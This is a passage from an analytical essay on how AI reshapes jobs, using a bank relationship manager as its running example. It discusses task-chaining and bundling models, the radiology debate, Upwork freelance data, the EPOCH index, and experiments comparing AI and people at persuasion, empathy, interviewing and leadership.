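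The survey has weaknesses. Its scientists came from online panels, which may attract keen users of AI, and Google sells the tools in question. A longer backlog can sometimes help, because a laboratory that can run ten experiments a year does better choosing them from 200 ideas than from 20, if it can tell which are good. Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not look at the quality of the waiting hypotheses. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so the extra ideas are less likely to be the best ones.

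The bottleneck differs by field. Mathematicians and computer scientists can check a proof or a program on a computer, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system. Gamble reports that close to a third of scientists in the physical sciences and engineering named experiments or data collection as their main constraint, compared with nearly a quarter of scientists overall. An extra afternoon is much more useful to a biologist who can spend it on experiments than to one who is waiting for a machine that another team has booked until spring.

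The same distinction applies to the bank. If loans wait a week because too few people review them, the nine freed hours are most useful for reviewing loans, and having managers find new clients would lengthen the queue. If loans wait because a credit committee meets once a month, extra hours from managers will not speed up approval, and the bank should change the committee's schedule before it decides how many managers it needs.

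## Which tasks can be taken out of a job without harming the rest?

Redesigning the relationship manager's job usually begins with removing a task, most likely the credit memo. The bank could give the memo to an AI system, a specialist team or a lower-paid colleague. A list of tasks shows how many hours the memo takes, but not how much the manager's other work suffers when someone else writes it.

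### Why one person does several tasks

In 1992 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described the size of a job as a compromise between skill and the cost of coordination. People who do fewer things get better at them, but a firm that divides work more finely has to spend more on coordinating its workers, and at some point this costs more than the extra skill is worth.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by researchers at MIT, Microsoft and Yale, turns the compromise into a formula:

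cost of a job = skill needed for all its tasks × (time spent on them + time spent handing over the result)

A worker's pay depends on every skill the job needs, even when the worker is using only some of them. For example, a university pays a professor's full rate for the minutes spent wiping the board. It could send a lower-paid worker to do it, but finding one and holding up the lecture would cost more than the university saved.

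Suppose three tasks follow one another. The first needs 3 units of skill and 1 hour, the second needs 1 unit and 2 hours, and the third needs 2 units and 2 hours. Explaining the first task's result to a new person takes 3 hours, and explaining the second's takes half an hour.

| Who does the tasks | Cost if hand-overs are free | Cost with hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 9 | 18.5 |
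| One person for tasks 1 and 2, another for 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One person for task 1, another for 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One person for everything | 30 | 30 |

Because hand-overs take time, the firm does slightly better by giving the first two tasks to one person than by using three specialists, which would otherwise be by far the cheapest option. It pays for the first task's skill during the second task too, but avoids the 3-hour explanation.

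AI can shift this compromise toward either merged or separate jobs. The February 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives an example of a long, easy task and a short, difficult one, with a 5-hour hand-over between them. Two specialists cost 26 and one generalist costs 36. If AI reduces both tasks to 2 units of skill and 2 hours, the generalist costs 16 and the specialists cost 18, so the firm merges the jobs. But AI could also write the notes that one worker passes to the next. If that shortened the hand-over to 3 hours, the specialists would cost 14 and the firm would keep the jobs apart. The October version therefore makes no prediction about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

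### One check for several steps

In the short run, a firm takes its jobs and wages as given and chooses only which steps of the work go to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* uses "step" for the smallest unit of work. A person has to check any step that AI does by itself. But AI can also do several consecutive steps in a row, with a person checking only the final output. The paper calls this a chain. If the output is wrong, the person runs the whole chain again, so on average

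time for a chain = time to check the last step / probability that AI gets every step right

Suppose a credit memo takes three steps: gathering the client's accounts, deciding which risks matter, and drafting the text. Gathering and drafting would each take the manager half an hour, and AI always gets them right. Deciding which risks matter takes the manager 8 minutes, and AI gets it right 70 per cent of the time. Checking any AI output takes 10 minutes.

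| How the bank divides the memo | Calculation | Manager's minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI does every step, with a check after each | 10 + 10/0.7 + 10 | 34 |
| Manager decides on the risks, AI does the rest | 10 + 8 + 10 | 28 |
| AI does all three steps, with one check at the end | 10/0.7 | 14 |

Considered alone, the middle step should go to the manager. The manager can do it in 8 minutes, while even an AI that never made a mistake would need a 10-minute check. But if the manager does it, the AI's work before and after that step must be checked separately. If AI does the whole chain, the work needs only one check, so the bank saves time by giving AI a step that a person does better. With these numbers, the chain is the best choice whenever it succeeds more than 36 per cent of the time.

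In the paper's own, more extreme example, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 per cent of the time, and the whole chain works about once in four attempts. The chain still takes 15.6 units of time, against 35.4 if each step is assigned separately to the person or AI, whichever does it better. Most of the gain comes from the first step, which takes 25 units when done separately but which AI nearly always gets right inside a chain. The researchers prove that however large a person's advantage at one step, there are possible neighbouring steps that would make it take less time to give that step to AI.

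This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If the manager also had to review the risk decision, and the check took 20 minutes instead of 10, the full chain would take 29 minutes, slightly longer than when the manager makes the decision. The bank's best option would then be to have AI do all three steps with two checks, one after the risk decision and one after the draft, which would take about 24 minutes (10/0.7 + 10). The researchers acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but argue that they are still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than doing the extra step separately.

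The model also assumes that the person notices every failure. If the manager misses half of the bad memos, fewer go back for another attempt and the average time falls to about 12 minutes, which a bank that measured only time would record as an improvement. But more than one in six accepted memos would then contain a wrong decision about risk.

### Why the order of the work matters

A chain can include only consecutive steps, so a job gains more when the steps that suit AI are next to each other than when they are scattered. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that do not. If they alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the job takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are consecutive, AI does both with a single check, and the time falls to about 24. Both versions of the job would have the same exposure score.

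The February version compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI prepare the background research, slides and examples in one block, then check the result once. A tutor does similar work in small pieces while finding out what a student has misunderstood. By the same reasoning, the bank could hand AI the preparation for a client meeting much more easily than parts of the meeting itself.

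Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. In the researchers' two-step example, where AI quality runs from 0 to 1, improving it from 0.5 to 0.92 cuts the time from 14 units to about 10, because AI does only the easier step. Above 0.92 a chain becomes worthwhile, and improving quality from there to 1 cuts the time to 4. Automation also happens in jumps in Gans and Goldfarb's model, but because of the focus mechanism.

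### Three tests with records of AI use

The researchers looked for signs of chains in two sets of data. For American occupations, they asked a language model to put each O*NET task list in a sensible order. For business processes such as procurement, they used a catalogue in which practitioners had already recorded 13,482 steps in order. They used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to judge which steps AI was doing.

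The researchers first tested whether the steps done by AI come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, longer in both cases than when they shuffled the data at random. Runs were still short, since an average of 1.45 means that more than half were a single step.

The second test compared similar tasks in different occupations. AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after, allowing for the type of occupation or the type of work. That is a sizeable difference, since AI did only about 13 per cent of all O*NET tasks. Whether AI did a task two places away made no difference. If the only cause were that some occupations use Claude more than others, tasks two places away would probably have mattered too. But neighbouring tasks may resemble each other, so AI could be good at both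 without anyone having chained them.

The evidence is weakest for the third prediction, that AI does less of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered. In the business processes, when scattering was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In the occupations, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The February version found a significant effect there, but its measure of scattering counted more tasks as exposed than its control for exposure did, so the measure probably picked up some of the effect of exposure itself. The October version uses the same tasks for both.

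The researchers prefer the business-process result because people who knew the work recorded the order of the steps. That is reasonable, but the researchers had to borrow the labels for AI use from the most similar O*NET tasks, and only 4 per cent of the steps received a label. They also stress that all three results are associations and do not show causation. The records cover conversations with a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about agents that work through many steps by themselves, where longer chains are most likely. The researchers did not test the long-run part of the model, in which firms redraw jobs, because they think too little time has passed.

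### Weak and strong bundles

In a chain, AI does several steps in a row because checking once takes less effort than checking each step. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies the opposite force, the loss from separating a task from the rest of the job. In its model, a job has two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one of them or do that task alone and leave the worker with the other.

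A job is a weak bundle of tasks if a task can be separated from the rest with little loss. AI then takes over that task, the job narrows, and the firm needs fewer people unless demand grows enough to make up for it. In a strong bundle, separating the task causes a large loss, so AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker. Garicano and colleagues argue that exposure scores don't account for this difference because "labor markets price jobs, not tasks".

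The bank can estimate how strong its own bundle is. A memo costs $180 when the manager writes it and $50 when a program does, so using the program saves $130. But a manager who did not write the memo has to read up on the client before the next meeting. If that takes half an hour, it costs $30 and the bundle is weak. If it takes more than 2 hours and 10 minutes, it costs more than the program saves, and the bank should leave the memo with the manager.

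Separating tasks can make people lose shared context and spend time catching up. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* gives two more reasons separating tasks can cause problems: one person may have to accept liability for all of them, or doing one may make the worker better at another. According to a summary of a July 2026 talk, Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano added that firms can sometimes measure only the combined result of several tasks. If a loan fails, for example, the bank may be unable to tell whether the memo missed something or the manager negotiated badly, but if one person did both, it at least knows whom to ask.

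These reasons apply to some jobs far more than others. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* gives the trial lawyer as an example of a strong bundle, because the parts of the work depend so closely on one another. A March 2026 news article, *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, warns that software engineers are especially at risk. Writing code is easy to separate from the rest of their work, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that software releases have risen far less than the amount of code, so the remaining tasks may still need a lot of people.

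In the July talk, Garicano called unbundling, not automation, the real threat to workers. If AI makes coordination easier, it can take more tasks out of strong bundles too, and may leave a stripped-down job that many more people could do. The strength of an occupation's bundle can therefore change. For example, a good AI summary of the client's file could cut the time the manager needs to catch up from three hours to one, and turn a strong bundle into a weak one.

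### Are radiologists a good test?

Radiology is the standard example of a strong bundle. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. A year later, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet in 2025 the United States offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, 4 per cent more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to figures from Mousa's article quoted in A Learning Day's piece of the same title (2025).

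The trend has continued. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, from June 2026, reports that the number of American radiologists has grown by 17 per cent since 2016, that their average pay has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000 (about 60 per cent before inflation), and that vacancies are still near their record. Because pay has grown much faster than the number of radiologists, demand seems to have outrun the supply of trained people.

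Garicano's explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases. In *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, an interview with the investment firm William Blair, he says such a job stays together partly because of responsibility for the diagnosis, and partly because the context lost by taking out the part AI can do may outweigh the savings.

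*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) provides some experimental evidence that reading a scan depends on knowledge from outside the scan. Professional radiologists did not perform better on average when given AI predictions, but they did when given the patient's clinical background. A hospital could give an AI system the same background, though, and then the need for context would no longer be a reason to keep a person on the task.

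The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan concluded that the model of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete. In a June 2025 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he said that as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing.

Ben_West (2025) offers a simpler, legal explanation. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that radiology is a poor guide to other work because patients may not legally replace a human radiologist with AI. This is a serious objection. Garicano and colleagues could answer that liability is part of what makes a bundle strong, but a legal ban would protect radiologists even if their tasks were easy to separate. A better test would compare places or types of scan where AI may legally report alone with those where it may not.

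Until somebody runs such a test, we know from radiology only that an occupation can grow for a decade after AI beats its members at one of their main tasks, not how much of that growth came from the bundle, the law or rising demand. The economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune concludes from radiology that most jobs will probably be reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI makes a leap to general intelligence, but one legally protected occupation cannot support a conclusion about most jobs.

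### Jobs can change without automation

Garicano and colleagues ask whether the tasks in an existing job can be separated. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks how firms divide tasks into jobs. In his model, tasks differ in how much expertise they need, and a job's wage depends on the task that needs the most, so it is expensive to have an expert do routine work. But if the firm gives the routine work to someone else, whoever receives the result has to reconstruct what that person did.

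At the bank, an analyst who costs $30 an hour could write a memo in three hours, for $90. If the manager, who costs $60 an hour, then needed two hours to reconstruct the analyst's reasoning, the total would be $210. The manager can write the memo alone for $180, so the manager keeps the task. If the bank then bought an AI tool that answered questions about the analyst's file and cut the reconstruction to one hour, the total would fall to $150, and the bank would move its memos to analysts. Both jobs would change even though the AI had not taken over any task, so the bank could not explain the change from records of which tasks AI performs.

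When a machine does take over a task, Gans finds that the effect on the job depends on how people use the machine. If it has standard inputs and outputs, the job splits around it, because anyone can supply the inputs and collect the outputs. If running the machine takes knowledge that the worker already has, a job in the middle of the hierarchy tends to widen. A program that needs only a standard form would take work out of the manager's job, while one that needs somebody to explain the client's business would probably add to it.

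Gans also finds that a strong bundle can protect a senior job while the junior job disappears. Suppose the bank's analysts write the memos, and the bank then buys a memo-writing tool that only a manager who knows the client can use well. The managers keep their jobs and take over the memos, and the bank no longer needs the analysts. Researchers who followed only the managers would find no harm from AI because they would miss the analysts' lost jobs.

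Estimates that hold job boundaries fixed can therefore be wrong in both directions. An exposure score counts the manager's 12 hours of document work as work that AI could speed up, but if the manager learns about the client from the memos, the bank may remove little of that work from the job. The same score treats the decision about which risks matter as safe, although a chain might absorb it. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of these measures, concludes that scores based on treating tasks as independent will be systematically wrong about which jobs are at risk.

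Some firms already seem to be moving the boundaries between jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring. If the bank merged its analysts' and managers' jobs, separate forecasts for each would describe jobs that no longer existed.

### New combinations of freelance work

The most direct recent evidence on how AI changes the bundles of tasks in a job comes from Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and Upwork, compared job posts that mention AI skills, tools or output with other posts. They sorted the work into more than 400 standard tasks and looked at which ones clients asked for together.

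In this study, a pair of tasks counts as uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI. On average, uncommon pairs made up 8.4 per cent of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4 per cent in other posts. Some clients, for example, wanted one person to generate video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics. AI-related posts also listed slightly more tasks, an average of 3.35 compared with 3.19 in other posts.

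Clients offered fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher for these projects than for other posts in the same category and month, but hourly rates only 1.5 per cent higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts also worked 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days. Clients seem to have been buying bigger projects, perhaps because AI makes it worthwhile to try more versions.

The results are consistent with AI changing which tasks belong together, but much of the difference may come from how Chin and colleagues defined an AI-related post. A post that asks for AI skills naturally contains combinations of tasks that were rare before generative AI. Among pairs of traditional tasks in AI-related posts, between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent were uncommon, depending on how AI tasks were identified. That is close to the 2.4 per cent in other posts, although the two figures weight posts differently.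 The study therefore shows clients adding AI to familiar work much more clearly than it shows AI rearranging that work, and Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is rearranging it.

The study has other limits. Posts record what clients asked for, not what freelancers did, and a language model classified which posts were AI-related. Chin and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that they represent the whole labour market. Freelance work is also an unusual place to look for strong bundles, since clients mostly post work they can hand to a stranger.

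That makes Upwork a better place to observe weak bundles. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, but only about 1.3 per cent of Upwork posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. A client who needs a blog post can easily separate the writing from everything else and give it to a chatbot. Of 63 categories of work, 43 either lost share on Upwork when people used ChatGPT for them relatively often or gained share when they did not. The other 20 did not follow this pattern, so substitution explains only part of the change.

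Ordinary job advertisements raise a similar problem on a much larger scale. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) uses 750 million Chinese advertisements and finds that technical work increasingly appears in the same advertisement as coordination, documentation and compliance. Employers may be widening jobs, but advertisements often contain stock phrases about coordination and reporting, and the paper explicitly does not treat the pattern as evidence of job redesign.

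### Can task-based models cope?

Narayanan asks people whether they could break their own job into well-defined tasks, so that automating every task would automate the job. He suspects that most would say no, and that the idea seems plausible only for jobs we know less well. This is a good objection to treating a list of tasks as a complete description of a job, but a weaker one to task-based models in general, because economists can add the connections between tasks to those models.

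*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) reviews earlier task-based models, including some in which a job requires several tasks that the firm cannot buy separately. It finds that in most of the earlier models workers can move between tasks without difficulty, and offers one in which moving can be easy, difficult or impossible. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann model the whole economy, with occupations that bundle tasks and workers who have a different level of skill in each task.

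Models of chains are also compatible with the older task models. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* shows that if many firms each organise work in steps, their combined output can follow the kind of formula economists use for tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. The researchers therefore say the two approaches are "not in competition". The proof requires strong assumptions, including that all firms organise their work identically and differ only in how effectively they use AI.

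Economists still usually begin with tasks. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) calls the approach "a natural starting point" for studying automation, though its model leaves out how firms build jobs from tasks. Lists of tasks are easy to collect and compare, but nobody has a similarly complete record of how tasks depend on each other.

Economy-wide statistics cannot fill that gap, because data combined across firms no longer show the order in which tasks are done. The bank would have to collect the information itself. It could ask managers to record, for a month, how long they spend checking AI drafts and catching up on memos that somebody else wrote. It could also give some managers AI-written memos while others keep writing their own, then compare how well each group answers clients' questions.

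## Are people better than AI at leadership and relationship work?

Once a bank's relationship managers no longer write credit memos, the bank has to decide how they should use the freed time. The usual advice is to spend it on clients and junior staff, because people are supposedly better than machines at working with both. Such advice has relied on lists of human strengths since the 1950s.

### Fitts's list and its critics

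In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that contained 11 statements about whether people or machines perform a function better. Such lists were later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and designers still use them to divide work. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) argues that the list has lasted because it captures the main reason to automate anything, which is that the machine does it better.

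The comparisons are out of date. Fitts's team judged that computers deduced faster and more accurately than the human brain, but noted that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, from examples to a general rule. Today's AI models learn from examples. The team had warned that they could not "foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to such lists because automating a task changes the work that people still do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. This objection would hold even if every comparison were up to date. Suppose the bank gives client email to AI because machines are faster, and leaves meetings to the manager because people are better at them. The manager now hears from clients mainly when something has gone wrong, and goes into meetings without the small news that used to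 arrive by email. This makes the meetings harder than the bank expected when it divided the work.

Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines work well together. De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of this kind don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. A bank deciding whether to buy software needs to know that, but it should expect the answer to change once the software is in use.

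### How the EPOCH index works

The best-known recent list comes from Loaiza and Rigobon, who started from what they think AI does badly. It struggles, they argue, with small amounts of data, with cases far outside its training data, with problems that have several defensible answers, with relationships, and with beliefs that go against the data. According to the blog post *How humans and AI can complement each other in the workplace* (2025), they then interviewed experts to find the human capabilities that fill these gaps. The five groups they settled on spell EPOCH:

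- empathy and emotional intelligence
- presence, networking and connectedness
- opinion, judgement and ethics
- creativity and imagination
- hope, vision and leadership

To turn the list into an index, Loaiza and Rigobon grouped the roughly 19,000 tasks in O*NET into 750 clusters of similar tasks, since O*NET words each task for a single occupation. One cluster, for example, covers building sales websites in any occupation. They gave each cluster an EPOCH score and scores for risk of automation and potential for augmentation, according to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings*. They then compared the scores with changes in American employment between 2016 and 2024.

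All five groups of capabilities were associated with job growth, hope most strongly and opinion next. High automation scores were associated with job losses, as were high augmentation scores, because a firm may need fewer workers if each one works faster. MIT Sloan (2025) adds that the tasks O*NET introduced in 2024 scored higher on EPOCH than its existing tasks or the ones it dropped that year.

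This growth is weak evidence about what AI can't do, since six of the eight years came before ChatGPT. Demand for high-scoring occupations such as childcare providers and clinical psychologists could also have grown for reasons unrelated to software. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) offers a different reading of O*NET. It finds that occupations more exposed to AI came to require a narrower range of capabilities between 2011 and 2025.

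The scores also depend on somebody's judgement of how people compare with machines. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, objects that the index needs a good analysis of AI's capabilities, especially compared with human ones, and that we don't yet have one. When the OECD asked experts to rate AI against the requirements of human jobs, the experts found the categories ambiguous and the measurement scale confusing. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* takes its scores for human advantage from three language models instead of human raters.

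Another difficulty is that EPOCH mixes different kinds of claim. Rigobon's slides *The EPOCH of AI* (2026) list communication, trust and human interaction together. Whether people communicate better than AI is a question about performance that a trial can answer. Trust depends partly on what the client is willing to believe, and human interaction requires a human by definition.

The manager could therefore have an advantage with clients for any of three reasons. People might do the work better, clients might prefer a person even when the work is equally good, or the relationship might be what the client is buying, in which case AI would be a different service.

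### Persuasion against champions

The strongest evidence on performance concerns persuasion, which a banker needs for winning clients and agreeing terms. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their views moved than those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

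| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

The expert debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the researchers adjusted for chance, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments did better than AI's average.

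AI won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The persuasive effect depended on how many claims people heard, and people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A bank should find that alarming, since a system that is good at persuading clients could be persuading them of things that aren't true.

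The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. In the fourth experiment, canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

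All of this persuasion took place in writing between strangers, unlike a banker's visit to a client of ten years. A reply of 294 words takes about two minutes to say aloud, so much of AI's speed would be useless in a spoken conversation, and at human speed AI only tied with the best people. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. They acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, or to experienced salespeople and negotiators. The banker may well be better than AI at persuading a long-standing client, but no study has shown this.

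### Comfort and interviews

AI does well at written empathy too. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply written by either a person or an AI model. The AI replies left them feeling more heard. In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate than Expert Humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked outside readers to compare AI's replies with those of trained crisis staff. The readers found AI's more compassionate, even when they knew who had written each reply. But they were judging replies to other people's troubles, and it is easier to be detached about those than about replies to your own.

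Job interviews are closer to the manager's work, because an interviewer has to draw out information and make a good impression on a stranger. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 per cent more job offers than those interviewed by people and were 17 per cent more likely to still be in the job after a month. They rated the experience about the same, and their transcripts contained more information relevant to the job.

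Recruiters had predicted the opposite. Given their mistake, a bank should be cautious about its own managers' confidence that clients open up only to them. A first meeting made up mostly of standard questions about a business is similar to a first-round interview, so the performance argument for giving it to a person is now weak.

### Do people want a person anyway?

Researchers can test preference separately from performance by keeping a message the same and changing whether it is labelled as human or AI. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments of this kind with 6,282 people. AI wrote the replies, but recipients felt more supported by those they thought a person had written, especially when the reply expressed shared feeling or care. Many would rather wait for a person's reply than get one from a chatbot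 at once. Yin and colleagues also found that people felt less heard when they learned that AI had written to them.

People in Rubin and colleagues' experiments also valued a human reply less when they suspected that AI had helped with it. If a bank's relationship manager uses AI to write a sympathetic email to a client whose business has failed, the client could therefore value the email less. If the bank wants clients to value personal attention, it may have to have managers write some emails without AI.

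Whether people prefer a human or an AI depends heavily on the situation. When Jabarian and Henkel let job applicants choose, 78 per cent picked the AI interviewer. People may be happy with a machine when they want a fair hearing at a convenient time, but usually not when they want sympathy.

In *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, Loaiza and Rigobon (2025) argue that people trust a chatbot only when little is at stake. They imagine typing symptoms into Google and being told that you have bone cancer and should have your arm amputated. Almost everyone would see a doctor, and then a second one, before having the surgery. But doctors can run tests and Google can't, so the example doesn't separate trust in people from trust in evidence. It also has no data behind it. A fairer comparison would be between patients' trust in a doctor and their trust in an AI system that had run the same tests.

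Company experience shows some demand for people, though perhaps not for many hours of their time. The Swedish payments company Klarna planned to have a chatbot handle 75 per cent of its customer service but later began recruiting service staff again. MIT Sloan's *4 human financial services activities that AI can't do* quotes its chief executive as saying that customers must know "there will be always a human if you want". He is promising access to a person, which a small team can provide if one customer in twenty asks for it.

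A preference for human service supports a job only if somebody pays for it. In the earlier example, an AI review of a client's loans cost the bank $2, while a manager's review took an hour and cost $60. If the two reviews are equally good, the human one has to be worth at least $58 more to the client or the bank. People who choose to wait for a human reply value one, but they might not pay $58 for it. A bank could find out by letting clients choose between a cheaper loan with AI service and a standard-price loan with a named manager.

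### What does a leader add?

Leadership is harder to test, because a leader's output is mostly other people's work. Deming (2017) offers a way to think about this in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*. He treats teamwork as trade. Colleagues gain when each does what they are relatively good at and they swap the results, but a swap loses some of the work's value to misunderstanding and delay. Each worker has a social skill between 0 and 1, and

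share of the work that survives a swap = one worker's skill × the other's skill

Suppose every loan needs one client review and one credit file. In a day, the manager can do 4 reviews or 2 files, while an analyst can do 2 reviews or 4 files. If each handles whole loans alone, they finish about 2.7 loans a day between them. If the manager does all the reviews and the analyst does all the files, and nothing is lost in the handover, they finish 4.

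| Manager's skill | Analyst's skill | Share that survives | Loans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.7, working separately |

When less than half of the swapped work survives, they do better if they stop swapping. If the manager's extra hours with juniors raised both skills from 0.7 to 0.9, the pair would finish about a third more loans without either of them getting better at reviews or files. This is a good argument for spending freed time on leadership in a team that often loses work between people, but a weak one if the team already works together smoothly or an AI system could prevent the same losses by keeping good shared notes.

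Deming found that jobs needing a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. The growth shows that employers valued social skill, but not whether people will always be the ones to supply it, because computers could do little of the coordinating in those years.

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) repeatedly put the same people in charge of randomly chosen groups, which let them separate a leader's effect from the quality of the team. The same people also led teams of AI agents, and their scores with human and AI teams had a correlation of 0.81. Good leaders of either kind of team asked more questions, took more turns in the conversation, and scored higher on social intelligence and general reasoning.

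The experiment shows that employers can measure leadership skill and that it carries over to managing AI agents. That strengthens the case for giving the manager more leadership work, since the team may soon include some of these agents. But every leader in the experiment was a person, so it can't show whether people lead better than AI would, and a chatbot can also ask questions and let others talk.

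*The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment at a financial technology company in which employees performed better after AI-generated feedback than after feedback from human managers. Telling employees that the feedback came from AI reduced the gain, though less so for those who had been there longer. This suggests that, in coaching junior bankers, a manager's advantage lies more in being someone they will listen to than in spotting their mistakes. The experiment predates today's language models, which could make the feedback better but wouldn't necessarily make people more willing to accept it.

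### When the relationship is the product

Some work should be done by a person even if AI could imitate it perfectly. The sociologist Allison Pugh interviewed and observed therapists, doctors, teachers, chaplains and others for *The Last Human Job* (2024). Their jobs share what she calls connective labour, which means understanding another person and reflecting that understanding back so that the person feels seen. A pupil may work harder, or a patient may stick to a treatment, because somebody has noticed them.

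Pugh doubts the common claim that machines will free people for this work by taking over the rest. Employers can fill the saved time with larger caseloads and more data entry, and connection often grows out of the routine tasks that machines would take over. Taking a patient's blood pressure, for example, gives a nurse a reason to sit down and ask how things are at home. Pugh also worries that well-off people will keep their human teachers and doctors while everyone else gets machines. A bank would make the same division if it sent its managers only to its most profitable clients.

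In one study covered by the review *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a midwife said that AI could replace midwives functionally "but never emotionally". Another said that AI would let midwives focus on the patient by cutting their workload. Both could be right, but the second outcome depends on the hospital letting midwives spend the saved time with patients.

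In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) tries to build this kind of work into an economic model. His premise is that AI's training data don't contain the first-personal experience of living through something. In his model, tasks that need such experience, and for which nothing else can substitute, stay with people however cheap computing becomes. Wages for these tasks also rise as AI gets cheaper, just as haircuts get more expensive when factories become more efficient. The price of what machines make falls, so work that only people can do becomes relatively more valuable. He also finds that existing exposure scores mostly measure how complex a task's thinking is and capture very little of its relational side.

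Wong's conclusion depends on his premise, which holds best when the client wants a banker who has actually had the relevant experience. AI models are trained on an enormous number of people's accounts of their own lives, so they can often say what someone with that experience would say. A founder about to sell a family business may still want to talk to somebody who has been through it, but probably doesn't care about the banker's personal experience when renewing an overdraft.

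### Which ground holds for which task

| The manager's task | Firmest ground for using a person |
|---|---|
| Explaining products and terms in writing | None. AI is at least as good, though someone must check its claims |
| Standard fact-finding with a new client | None on current evidence |
| Writing to a client in trouble | Preference, if the client believes a person wrote it |
| Persuading a long-standing client face to face | Performance, but untested |
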